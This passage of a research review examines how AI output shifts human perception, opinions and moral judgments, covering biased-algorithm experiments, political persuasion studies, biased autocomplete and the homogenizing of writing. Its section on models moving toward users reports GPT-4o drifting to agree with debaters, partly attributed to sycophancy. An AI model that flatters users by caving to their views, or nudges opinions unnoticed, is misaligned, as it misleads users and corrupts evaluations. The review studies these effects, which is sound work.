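More importantly, people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set, also shifted. They were 50.7% "more sad" in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3% across the session. Anchoring on the AI's answer to the current set cannot explain this increase. People had picked up the AI's general lean and applied it to new faces.

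The researchers also tested whether people learn the same bias from other people. One group saw answers from human participants, who had called 55% of sets "more sad". Two other groups received false information about their partner, which helps separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source. Each group had 50 people.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed answer when partner disagreed | First answers that were "more sad" |
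|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% in first block, 61.4% in last |
| AI | Human | 17% | 50.5% in first block, 55.3% in last |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49.0% in first block, 54.6% in last |
| Human | Human | 11% | 51.5% on average, no significant rise |

The basic comparison between AI and human partners is not quite fair, because the human partners had a much smaller bias to learn. The two groups with falsely labeled partners are more informative. Labeling a partner as an AI roughly doubled or tripled how often people deferred to it, whether the answers came from an AI or a human. Both the label and the partner's answers affected how far people's first answers drifted over time.

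This seems at odds with the New York experiment, where saying that the tags came from AI made little difference, but the two studies made different comparisons. Glickman and Sharot told some people that their partner was human, whereas Schroeder and colleagues did not tell one group where the tags came from. Those annotators may have guessed that a computer had produced them.

The chance-agreement term in Cohen's kappa gives a rough estimate of how such a lean would affect an agreement metric. Someone who answers "more sad" 49.9% of the time will match, by chance alone, an AI that does so 65.3% of the time on 50% of sets. If the person's rate rises to 61.4%, they will match on 53.5%. Percent agreement would rise by three or four points even if people could not tell which sets the AI called "more sad". Kappa would be less affected. But if the extra "more sad" answers fell mainly on borderline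 sets that the AI also called "more sad", percent agreement would rise further and kappa would rise too.

### Learning from an accurate algorithm

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved to the right. Each person did this alone 30 times and then worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. People again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

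With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger when separate groups spent five blocks with a single algorithm: the bias reached about 5 points and the improvement 3.6 points. The algorithm with errors in both directions produced no significant bias, although its answers were as far from the truth as the biased algorithm's, so an AI's errors apparently need to be consistent in direction to shift people's average answer.

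The result with the accurate algorithm complicates the case against exposure. People would also have agreed with that algorithm more, but because their own perception had improved. An evaluator without an answer key could not distinguish this improvement from the harmful case, and whether to count it as contamination is a separate question.

People misjudged how much each algorithm had affected them. They reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, although the two effects were about equal in size, whether the researchers measured them against each person's starting performance or on a common scale. They also reported no more influence from the biased algorithm than from the one with random errors. Asking raters whether a model has influenced them is therefore a weak safeguard, at least when the influence builds up over many small judgments.

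Glickman and Sharot also tested an AI system that they had not designed to be biased. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for 100 photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men, although men of any race make up 44% of financial managers in the United States. Fifty participants looked at these images three at a time for 1.5 seconds. Before and after seeing them, participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six real people of different races and genders.

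Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group of 50 looked at abstract patterns instead and went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The first group's shift covered about a ninth of the distance between their original answers and the proportion in the AI's images. This is good evidence that very brief exposure to ordinary AI output can shift a social judgment, even with no AI answer on the screen at the time. But some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study, since they answered the same question again just after looking at 100 screens of supposed financial managers.

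### After the AI is switched off

In the faces and dots tasks, people kept seeing the AI's answers throughout the session. Other researchers have removed the AI and studied what people did next. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose a fictional disease from images of tissue. A sample was positive if, for instance, dark cells outnumbered light ones. The task was easy enough that people working alone got nearly every sample right.

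A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each sample. It was always wrong on borderline samples, which had 40% dark and 60% light cells, and correct on all others. After a set number of samples, the researchers switched the AI off and participants continued alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used almost the same task and gave one group a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the borderline samples.

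| Experiment | AI on | After AI switched off | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, part of the AI's influence remained in every experiment. About half of the additional errors, relative to people who had worked alone, remained in the second 2023 experiment and the 2026 experiment, and nearly all remained in the third 2023 experiment. People also extended the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not.

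Practice did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment of 2023, half of the participants did the task alone first, with an error rate of 7% on the borderline samples. That rate rose to 37% when the researchers switched the AI on. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people either. In the 2026 experiment, people who had used the AI still repeated its mistake after it was gone, even though more than 80% of them said they had spotted errors and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

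The general warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. It may have reduced carry-over, because afterwards the warned group did not make significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not make significantly fewer errors than the unwarned group either, so a warning seems to be an easy precaution with uncertain benefits.

The same pattern appears among people with relevant training. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes an earlier study of medical trainees by Vicente and colleagues. After working with a biased AI, the trainees got 26% of the critical cases wrong on their own, compared with 1% in the control group. On new ambiguous cases, they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group. They made slightly fewer errors than the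 control group on the other cases, about 0% compared with 2%.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a shift in the trainees' threshold for a positive diagnosis could explain both results. The trainees would be right more often about cases on one side of the threshold and wrong more often about cases on the other. A rater who has absorbed a chatbot's idea of toxicity might similarly apply a new threshold to every comment. The effect would be greatest for borderline comments, so a check that used only obvious ones would miss it.

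These experiments allow a rough estimate of p for carry-over. People who had never used the AI disagreed with its wrong answers on about 93% to 99% of the critical samples. One session without a warning moved between 14% and 28% of those judgments to the AI's answer, even though the AI was no longer there. With a warning, the figure was about 10%. The value of 0.2 in the earlier example is therefore realistic for a single session of this kind of task. The formula also assumes that each later round moves the same share of the judgments that still differ. These experiments cannot test that because each had only one session.

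### From short sessions to everyday use

It is hard to know how well these numbers carry over to people who use chatbots for months or years. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects they found last. Ordinary users see far more AI output than anyone in these experiments, which could make drift larger. But they take long breaks, talk to other people and sometimes find out that the AI was wrong, which could reverse it.

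The tasks are also unusual in that few people have a settled opinion about the average mood of 12 faces, or any reason to defend one. Someone rating political statements or insults brings years of experience and may be harder to sway. Participants in the tissue experiments had learned the rule only minutes earlier, and the instructions presented the AI as a diagnostic tool, which gave it some authority. Whether AI can change opinions people already hold is a question for research on persuasion.

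Most of the algorithms were also biased on purpose, and people can easily learn a mistake that an AI makes every time. A language model's answers to similar questions can vary with the wording, and it may disagree with people in several directions. The dots experiment suggests that such errors would not change people's average judgment much. Drift is more likely where a model has a consistent bias, such as calling sarcastic comments toxic more often than people do, and where the other models people use share that bias. The moderate agreement between GPT-4 and Llama is compatible with a partly shared bias but does not show its direction.

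A large effect during AI use also does not guarantee that the effect will persist without the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes. Students who practised with a chatbot tutor scored 36 percentage points higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but did no better on an exam taken minutes later without the tutor. The reanalysis rules out an exam gain of more than about three points. The comparison with labelling is loose, because solving equations is a skill and not a matter of judgment. Still, the doubling of overlap in the New York experiment does not show what those annotators would do on their own a week later.

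In a workplace case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This change is much closer to the kind of drift that could affect reference judgments, but a case study cannot rule out other reasons for it.

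Long exposure can also change people's judgments without bringing them closer to the model's. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues mention an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors who had routinely used AI found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before its introduction. If the AI was still finding those growths, its agreement score against the doctors' unaided judgments would have fallen.

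## How far AI persuasion moves opinions, and for how long

Research on persuasion deals with opinions that people already hold, on subjects such as immigration, abortion or a presidential candidate. If AI can move those too, drift could affect opinion surveys as well as labelling tasks. In most experiments on AI persuasion, people state an opinion, talk with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then state the opinion again. A comparison group that has no such conversation, or hears the opposite case, shows how much of the change the AI caused.

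### Arguments about policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale and then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

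Compared with that group, people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ended up 10.5 points closer to the position it argued for. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the difference was 11.8 points. Both models are now old. Across all the models tested, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Training methods mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differing by over three points.

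Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. This implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as conversation did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results are compatible, because a smaller experiment can miss a three-point difference.

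One month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. A month is long compared with the single sessions in most perceptual experiments, but one follow-up cannot show whether the remaining shift is permanent or still fading.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Some techniques from political campaigning, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which bears on whether the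 resulting change of opinion counts as learning.

Ordinary chatbot answers are also full of factual claims, the main ingredient of persuasion, even when nobody intends them to persuade. But an answer that gives facts for both sides doesn't obviously push users toward either one. The effect on users would depend on which facts the model tends to select.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could also change people's minds about candidates during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, notes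 that the model was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Without a neutral group, the researchers compared the two sides with each other and compared each person's answers before and after the conversation.

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and a pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In Canada, an AI arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only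 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

It is not entirely clear how much participants knew. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, US participants were told that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. People who expect neutral information may be less guarded, which would make the US experiment more like ordinary chatbot use.

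More than a month later, 84% of the US participants answered a follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues estimated what fraction of each person's immediate change remained. For candidate preference it was 34%, or 25% on the cautious assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. The method is weak because the researchers randomly assigned people to a pro-Harris or pro-Trump AI, but not to a large or small change of mind, so whatever made someone change a lot could also have made the change last.

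A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. It gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but was too imprecise to rule out zero. Simulations by the same team suggest that this comparison would often miss a real effect that had partly faded. The US result is therefore compatible with the British one but adds little independent support for it. Lin and colleagues report no follow-up for Canada or Poland, where the immediate effects were larger.

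In Glickman and Sharot's perceptual experiments, participants deferred more to answers they believed came from an AI, but those answers came without reasons. Waldron, by contrast, describes a study in which AI arguments against conspiracy theories worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the content of the arguments seems to have mattered more than their source.

### Autocomplete and moral judgments

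People can receive an AI's opinion without asking for it, because email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish sentences, and those suggestions can favor one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardized tests in education and voting rights for felons. An AI assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased toward one side. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved toward the AI's position.

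Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in opinion at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is equivalent to about 12 or 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, at least as large as the typical effect of a conversation with a model arguing openly, though the comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ.

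Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments. Its explanation is that people using autocomplete write the biased views themselves, and psychologists have long known that stating a position can change what a person believes. This explanation is incomplete if the views of people who rejected the suggestions also shifted. Reading the suggestions may have brought some considerations to mind and crowded out others.

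Warnings about the AI's bias did not prevent the shift, whether people saw them before or after writing. A warning also did little in the tissue experiments while the AI was on. Most participants thought the biased suggestions were reasonable. The attitude survey came after the writing task in the same study, so the result does not show how much of the change would last a month.

Moral judgments are closer to the labels that AI evaluators collect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated, on a 9-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot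 argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. The averages moved slightly further, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the change lasted.

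It is harder to say how much of the change the chatbot caused, because it always pushed in the direction that extreme ratings tend to move on their own. Someone who usually rates an act 7 but happens to answer 8 one day will probably give a lower answer next time, whatever they discuss in between. The neutral conversations do not fully control for this regression to the mean in the comparison shown, because ratings there averaged about 5.5 and had less room to fall back. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every scenario would have been a simpler safeguard.

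The influence was also narrow. Participants also rated how severely each person should be punished, and an initial shift in those ratings disappeared after two weeks. The follow-up used the same scenarios, so the experiment shows that a changed judgment about a particular act can last, but not that people would apply a new moral standard to other acts. Carry-over to new items is well documented for perception but mostly assumed for opinions that people reach through argument.

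### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Reference judgments record what people say, but their actions may follow a different pattern, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments in which models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

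Persuasion raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, usually considered a small effect.

The researchers tested 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second, varying the model and its instructions. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects (0.05 and 0.18) were not distinguishable from zero. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of the eight approaches at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that could combine all the techniques.

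These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they do not show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because with only 15 data points a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Better evidence that the two effects work differently is that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who did.

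This limits what an evaluator can infer about opinions from behaviour. Users may start buying what a chatbot recommends or signing what it endorses without changing their opinions. A model scored against people's choices could also show a different amount of circular agreement from one scored against their stated views.

### From one conversation to a whole population

An effect of ten points in an experiment does not mean that public opinion will shift by ten points. The average shift depends on how much of the effect lasts and how many people it reaches:

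average shift = immediate effect × share retained × share of people reached

Suppose a conversation moves people 8 points on a 0–100 scale, 40% of the effect remains after a month, and a quarter of the population has such a conversation. The average opinion then moves by 8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.8 points. The result is sensitive to assumptions that no experiment has settled.

| Assumption changed | Average shift (points) |
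|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Only 8% of people reached | 0.3 |
| 40% of those reached hear the opposite case | 0.2 |
| Everyone reached | 3.2 |
| One conversation a month on the same issue, indefinitely | 1.3 |

In a Pew survey, 8% of US adults said they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. A chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it about the subject, which David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the voter experiments, calls a high bar in Waldron's article. These studies paid participants for their attention. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI's influence more than the difficulty of finding the right technique.

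The average shift is even smaller when persuaders push in opposite directions. If 60% of the people reached hear one side, 40% hear the other, and both sides are equally persuasive, the average shift is a fifth of what it would be if everyone heard the same side. Researchers randomized the direction of persuasion so that their experiments would not move public opinion overall. But the effects may not cancel completely. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris AI shifted Trump supporters more than the pro-Trump AI shifted Harris supporters. If there were equal numbers of Harris and Trump supporters and each voter talked to one of the two AIs at random, these effects would move the average about 0.6 points closer to Harris right after the conversations.

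The last row of the table assumes monthly conversations, with 40% of the accumulated shift surviving from each one to the next. The effect on the people reached then levels off at 5.3 points, measured just before each new conversation. If the 40% that survived the first month were permanent instead, twelve conversations would add up to 38 points. That seems implausible for most political opinions, and someone who has heard the arguments before would probably move less each time. Only repeated measurements over a longer period could show where the true effect falls between these extremes.

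A shift of 0.8 points would be hard to detect in a survey. With 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 1.9 points. The shift would also have little effect on an agreement metric. If opinions were spread evenly over the scale and the evaluator counted everything above 50 as "agree", about 0.8% of people would move from below 50 to above it, raising the score of a frozen model that always answers "agree" by 0.8 percentage points. The increase would be larger if many people were close to 50.

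Population averages may understate the problem for a particular evaluation, since evaluators do not draw raters evenly from the public. If all the raters had had a conversation of this kind, their average would move by 3.2 points. Small shifts in the same direction on many questions can also matter, because evaluators often combine hundreds of items into one score.

The largest gap in the argument is that researchers told almost all of these models which position to defend. The same model could push people in either direction, so the experiments measure how strongly AI can move opinions in a direction someone has chosen. For people to drift toward the model's views, its own answers must lean consistently one way. A chatbot that mildly favours one policy in millions of ordinary conversations could cause such drift, with no opposing persuader to offset it among people who use only that chatbot.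 But nobody has shown that mild, uninstructed leanings move opinions by anything like 8 points, and the experiments on deliberate persuasion probably give an upper range for the effect of a single conversation.

### Repeated use without a persuasive goal

Studies that follow people over several conversations provide evidence closer to everyday use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, the person's answers to a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the third. The chatbot had no assigned position to argue for.

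Most changes occurred in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation. Over the five days, people found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to follow its advice. That willingness rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, which is small but adds up to roughly a third of a standard deviation between the first and fifth days. Personalisation at first made people less willing to follow advice, perhaps because a chatbot that already seemed to know them felt intrusive. The gap then narrowed, especially in the questionnaire group.

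After the five days, participants were also more likely to find it acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots or share intimate information with them, although nobody had asked the chatbot to change these social attitudes. Because the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, it is hard to separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions repeatedly or thinking about the subject for a week.

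Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether users adopted the chatbot's views on relationships, so their study is not direct evidence of drift. It does cast doubt on the drift formula's assumption that the switching probability p is constant. If people become more willing to take advice as they get used to a chatbot, p could rise at first, then fall again after they receive bad advice.

Opinions looked more stable in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to the same chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. Each conversation had ten rounds, and the interface offered ready-made ways to question the chatbot's claims during the first three. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they held their original position and how much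 the conversation had changed their views.

Conviction mostly stayed near its starting level, and people with very strong convictions rarely lost them. Yet many of the same people reported moderate changes of opinion, particularly those who trusted language models more. They may have learned something or softened on a detail without giving up their main position. Or they may have misjudged how much they had changed, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots.

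People who trust AI might be easier to persuade, or they might just be readier to say that it influenced them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it relied on self-reports and had no comparison group of people who had not used a chatbot. The title's claim that AI persuades *only* susceptible people is therefore stronger than the evidence. The sample may also be unusually patient, since 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations.

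The two studies suggest that a few weeks of ordinary conversation can change how people relate to AI while leaving firm convictions largely in place. Neither measured agreement with the chatbot's own position before and after the conversations, which an estimate of drift would require. They also examined people's positions individually, so they provide little evidence about whether opinions across a population become more alike.

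### When the model moves toward the user

A person's and a model's opinions can converge in conversation even if the person's opinion doesn't change. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of both. They recruited 266 US adults, gave each a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, and had GPT-4o defend the view opposite to the participant's. Two groups debated with the model for at least ten minutes, and in one of them the model also had the participant's personal details and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

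| Average change on a 5-point scale | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated with a chatbot did not change their opinions significantly more than people who read the statement, but the model's position moved a lot. In the standard group, the distance between person and model fell by half, from 3.46 to 1.71 points. In 69 conversations, the gap closed without the two sides swapping positions. The model moved further than the person in 44 of these, and the person moved further in 22.

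The result for people is consistent with the large British experiments. The control group also read an argument, and written arguments moved opinions by about seven points in the British experiments. Talking to the standard chatbot added an estimated 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46. On a 0–100 scale, that interval is roughly −5 to 12, which includes the three extra points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation over a written message. The measure also counted movement in either direction, so a person who moved away from the model's position contributed as much as one who moved toward it.

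The model's shift has at least two possible causes. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, which can result from training chatbots on human feedback that rewards agreeable answers. GPT-4o also began each debate with an extreme position assigned by the researchers and ended, on average, nearer the middle of the scale, so some of the shift may be a return to the balanced answer it would normally give. Researchers could separate the two causes by having it debate people who hold the same view it was told to defend. If it still moved to the middle, agreement with the user would not explain the change.

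Whatever the cause, an evaluator who compared the two sides' opinions before and after such conversations would find much higher agreement afterward and could easily credit the AI with persuading people. Participants underestimated how far the gap had closed. Someone studying only the model might make the opposite mistake and conclude that it represents its users' opinions well, although it would give the next user a different answer to the same question.

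A language model can adapt this way without retraining because its answer depends on everything in the conversation so far. It can move toward a user's position in one conversation and start the next from its original position. Its scores are comparable over time only if the evaluator asks the questions in a fresh conversation with the same instructions each time.

Memory makes the change last longer. In the DeepMind study, the chatbot with memory began each session with a summary of the earlier ones, and commercial assistants now offer similar features. If developers ask customers to rate answers from the assistants they already use, the ratings may partly reflect what each assistant has stored about its user. Testing the same model without those memories would give a lower score even if the model and everyone's opinions had stayed the same.

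## Whether writing and opinions are becoming more alike

Some researchers think that AI is making whole populations more alike. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes a March 2026 opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write and think. Most of the evidence for this comes from texts, and texts can change without their authors changing at all. It therefore helps to separate three claims:

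- Texts that people write with AI help resemble one another more than texts they write alone.
- Published language as a whole has changed since chatbots became common.
- People's own language and views have changed, even when they work without AI.

Only a change in people's unassisted language or views counts as drift. The other changes affect agreement scores mainly when an evaluator uses texts as the standard, for example by comparing a model's summaries with summaries that people wrote with AI help.

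### Less variety or a different average

Homogenization is a fall in variety, and it can happen while the average stays the same. Suppose five people rate how rude a comment is on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows their original ratings and two ways those ratings could change.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Within one point of a model that answers 4 | Within one point of a model that answers 6 |
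|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Less variety | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 100% | 20% |
| Higher average | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 2.0 | 60% | 60% |

When people's ratings move closer together, a model that already gave the typical rating matches more people, and one that gave an unusual rating matches fewer. If everyone's rating instead rises by one point, so that the most common rating goes from 5 to 6, people differ as much as before, but a model that answers 6 now matches more of them.

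An evaluator who averages the ratings would miss the loss of variety, because the average is 4 both times, but one who compares the model with individual raters would see a large change. If models tend to give typical answers, homogenization will usually raise their scores. Homogenization could also bring a survey sample closer to a model whose answers vary little, even if the average opinion stayed the same.

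### Texts written with AI help

An early experiment found that AI ideas made short stories better but also more like each other (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

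Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings, which included how publishable the story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among people who wrote alone. Access to five ideas raised it by 0.72 points. The stories were also closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read.

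Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect that publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted work resembles other people's work more than about 63% of unassisted works do.

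*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. In a few of the studies, people's ideas were still somewhat more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. The similarity may have carried over from using AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary.

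People seem to add back some of the variety that models lack. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with ideas generated entirely by GPT-3 or GPT-4. The AI ideas were less varied in all five datasets, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

AI help can also change the opinion a text expresses. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of these, 27 used the model heavily, letting it generate roughly 40% or more of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access.

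The figure is a relative increase, and the comparison behind it isn't fully randomized, because people chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The 28 light users, 12 of whom refused to have the model write any of their essay, wrote essays similar in content to the control group's. If they also took sides as often as the control group, the increase for all 55 people would be about 34%.

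Even a fully randomized study would be about essays, not opinions. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought. A researcher who inferred public opinion from such essays would conclude that opinions had moved to the middle when they had not.

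### Why models from different companies may push the same way

There is good evidence that different companies' models share habits. If they didn't, people who used different models might stay as varied as before. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 195 debates from the *New York Times* in which several invited writers answered the same question. They put the same questions to models from five companies: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

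Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% had no close match in the same debate, compared with only 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while the others raised points such as cultural differences in what counts as clean.

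On questions with two clear sides, the models' essays also argued strongly for one side less often than the human essays did (63.4% compared with 76.1%). This fits the increase in neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found among heavy users, although they tested only one question.

Newspaper editors probably choose contributors who will disagree, which would exaggerate the contrast. Wenger and Kenett avoided this problem in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) by giving standard creativity tests to 102 ordinary participants and 22 chatbots. Dolan reports that a single chatbot's answers seemed about as original as a person's, but that the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

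In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported that models of different designs and from different companies gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make models more original, found that the prompts produced rarer ideas, but the models still drew on a shared set of ideas.

One likely cause is that companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so the models learn the same common associations. Companies also ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If raters everywhere like familiar, balanced arguments, each company will independently train its model to give them. Kim and colleagues found that what they call human-preference evaluators favoured both common arguments and essays by models, so this kind of training could reinforce the similarity.

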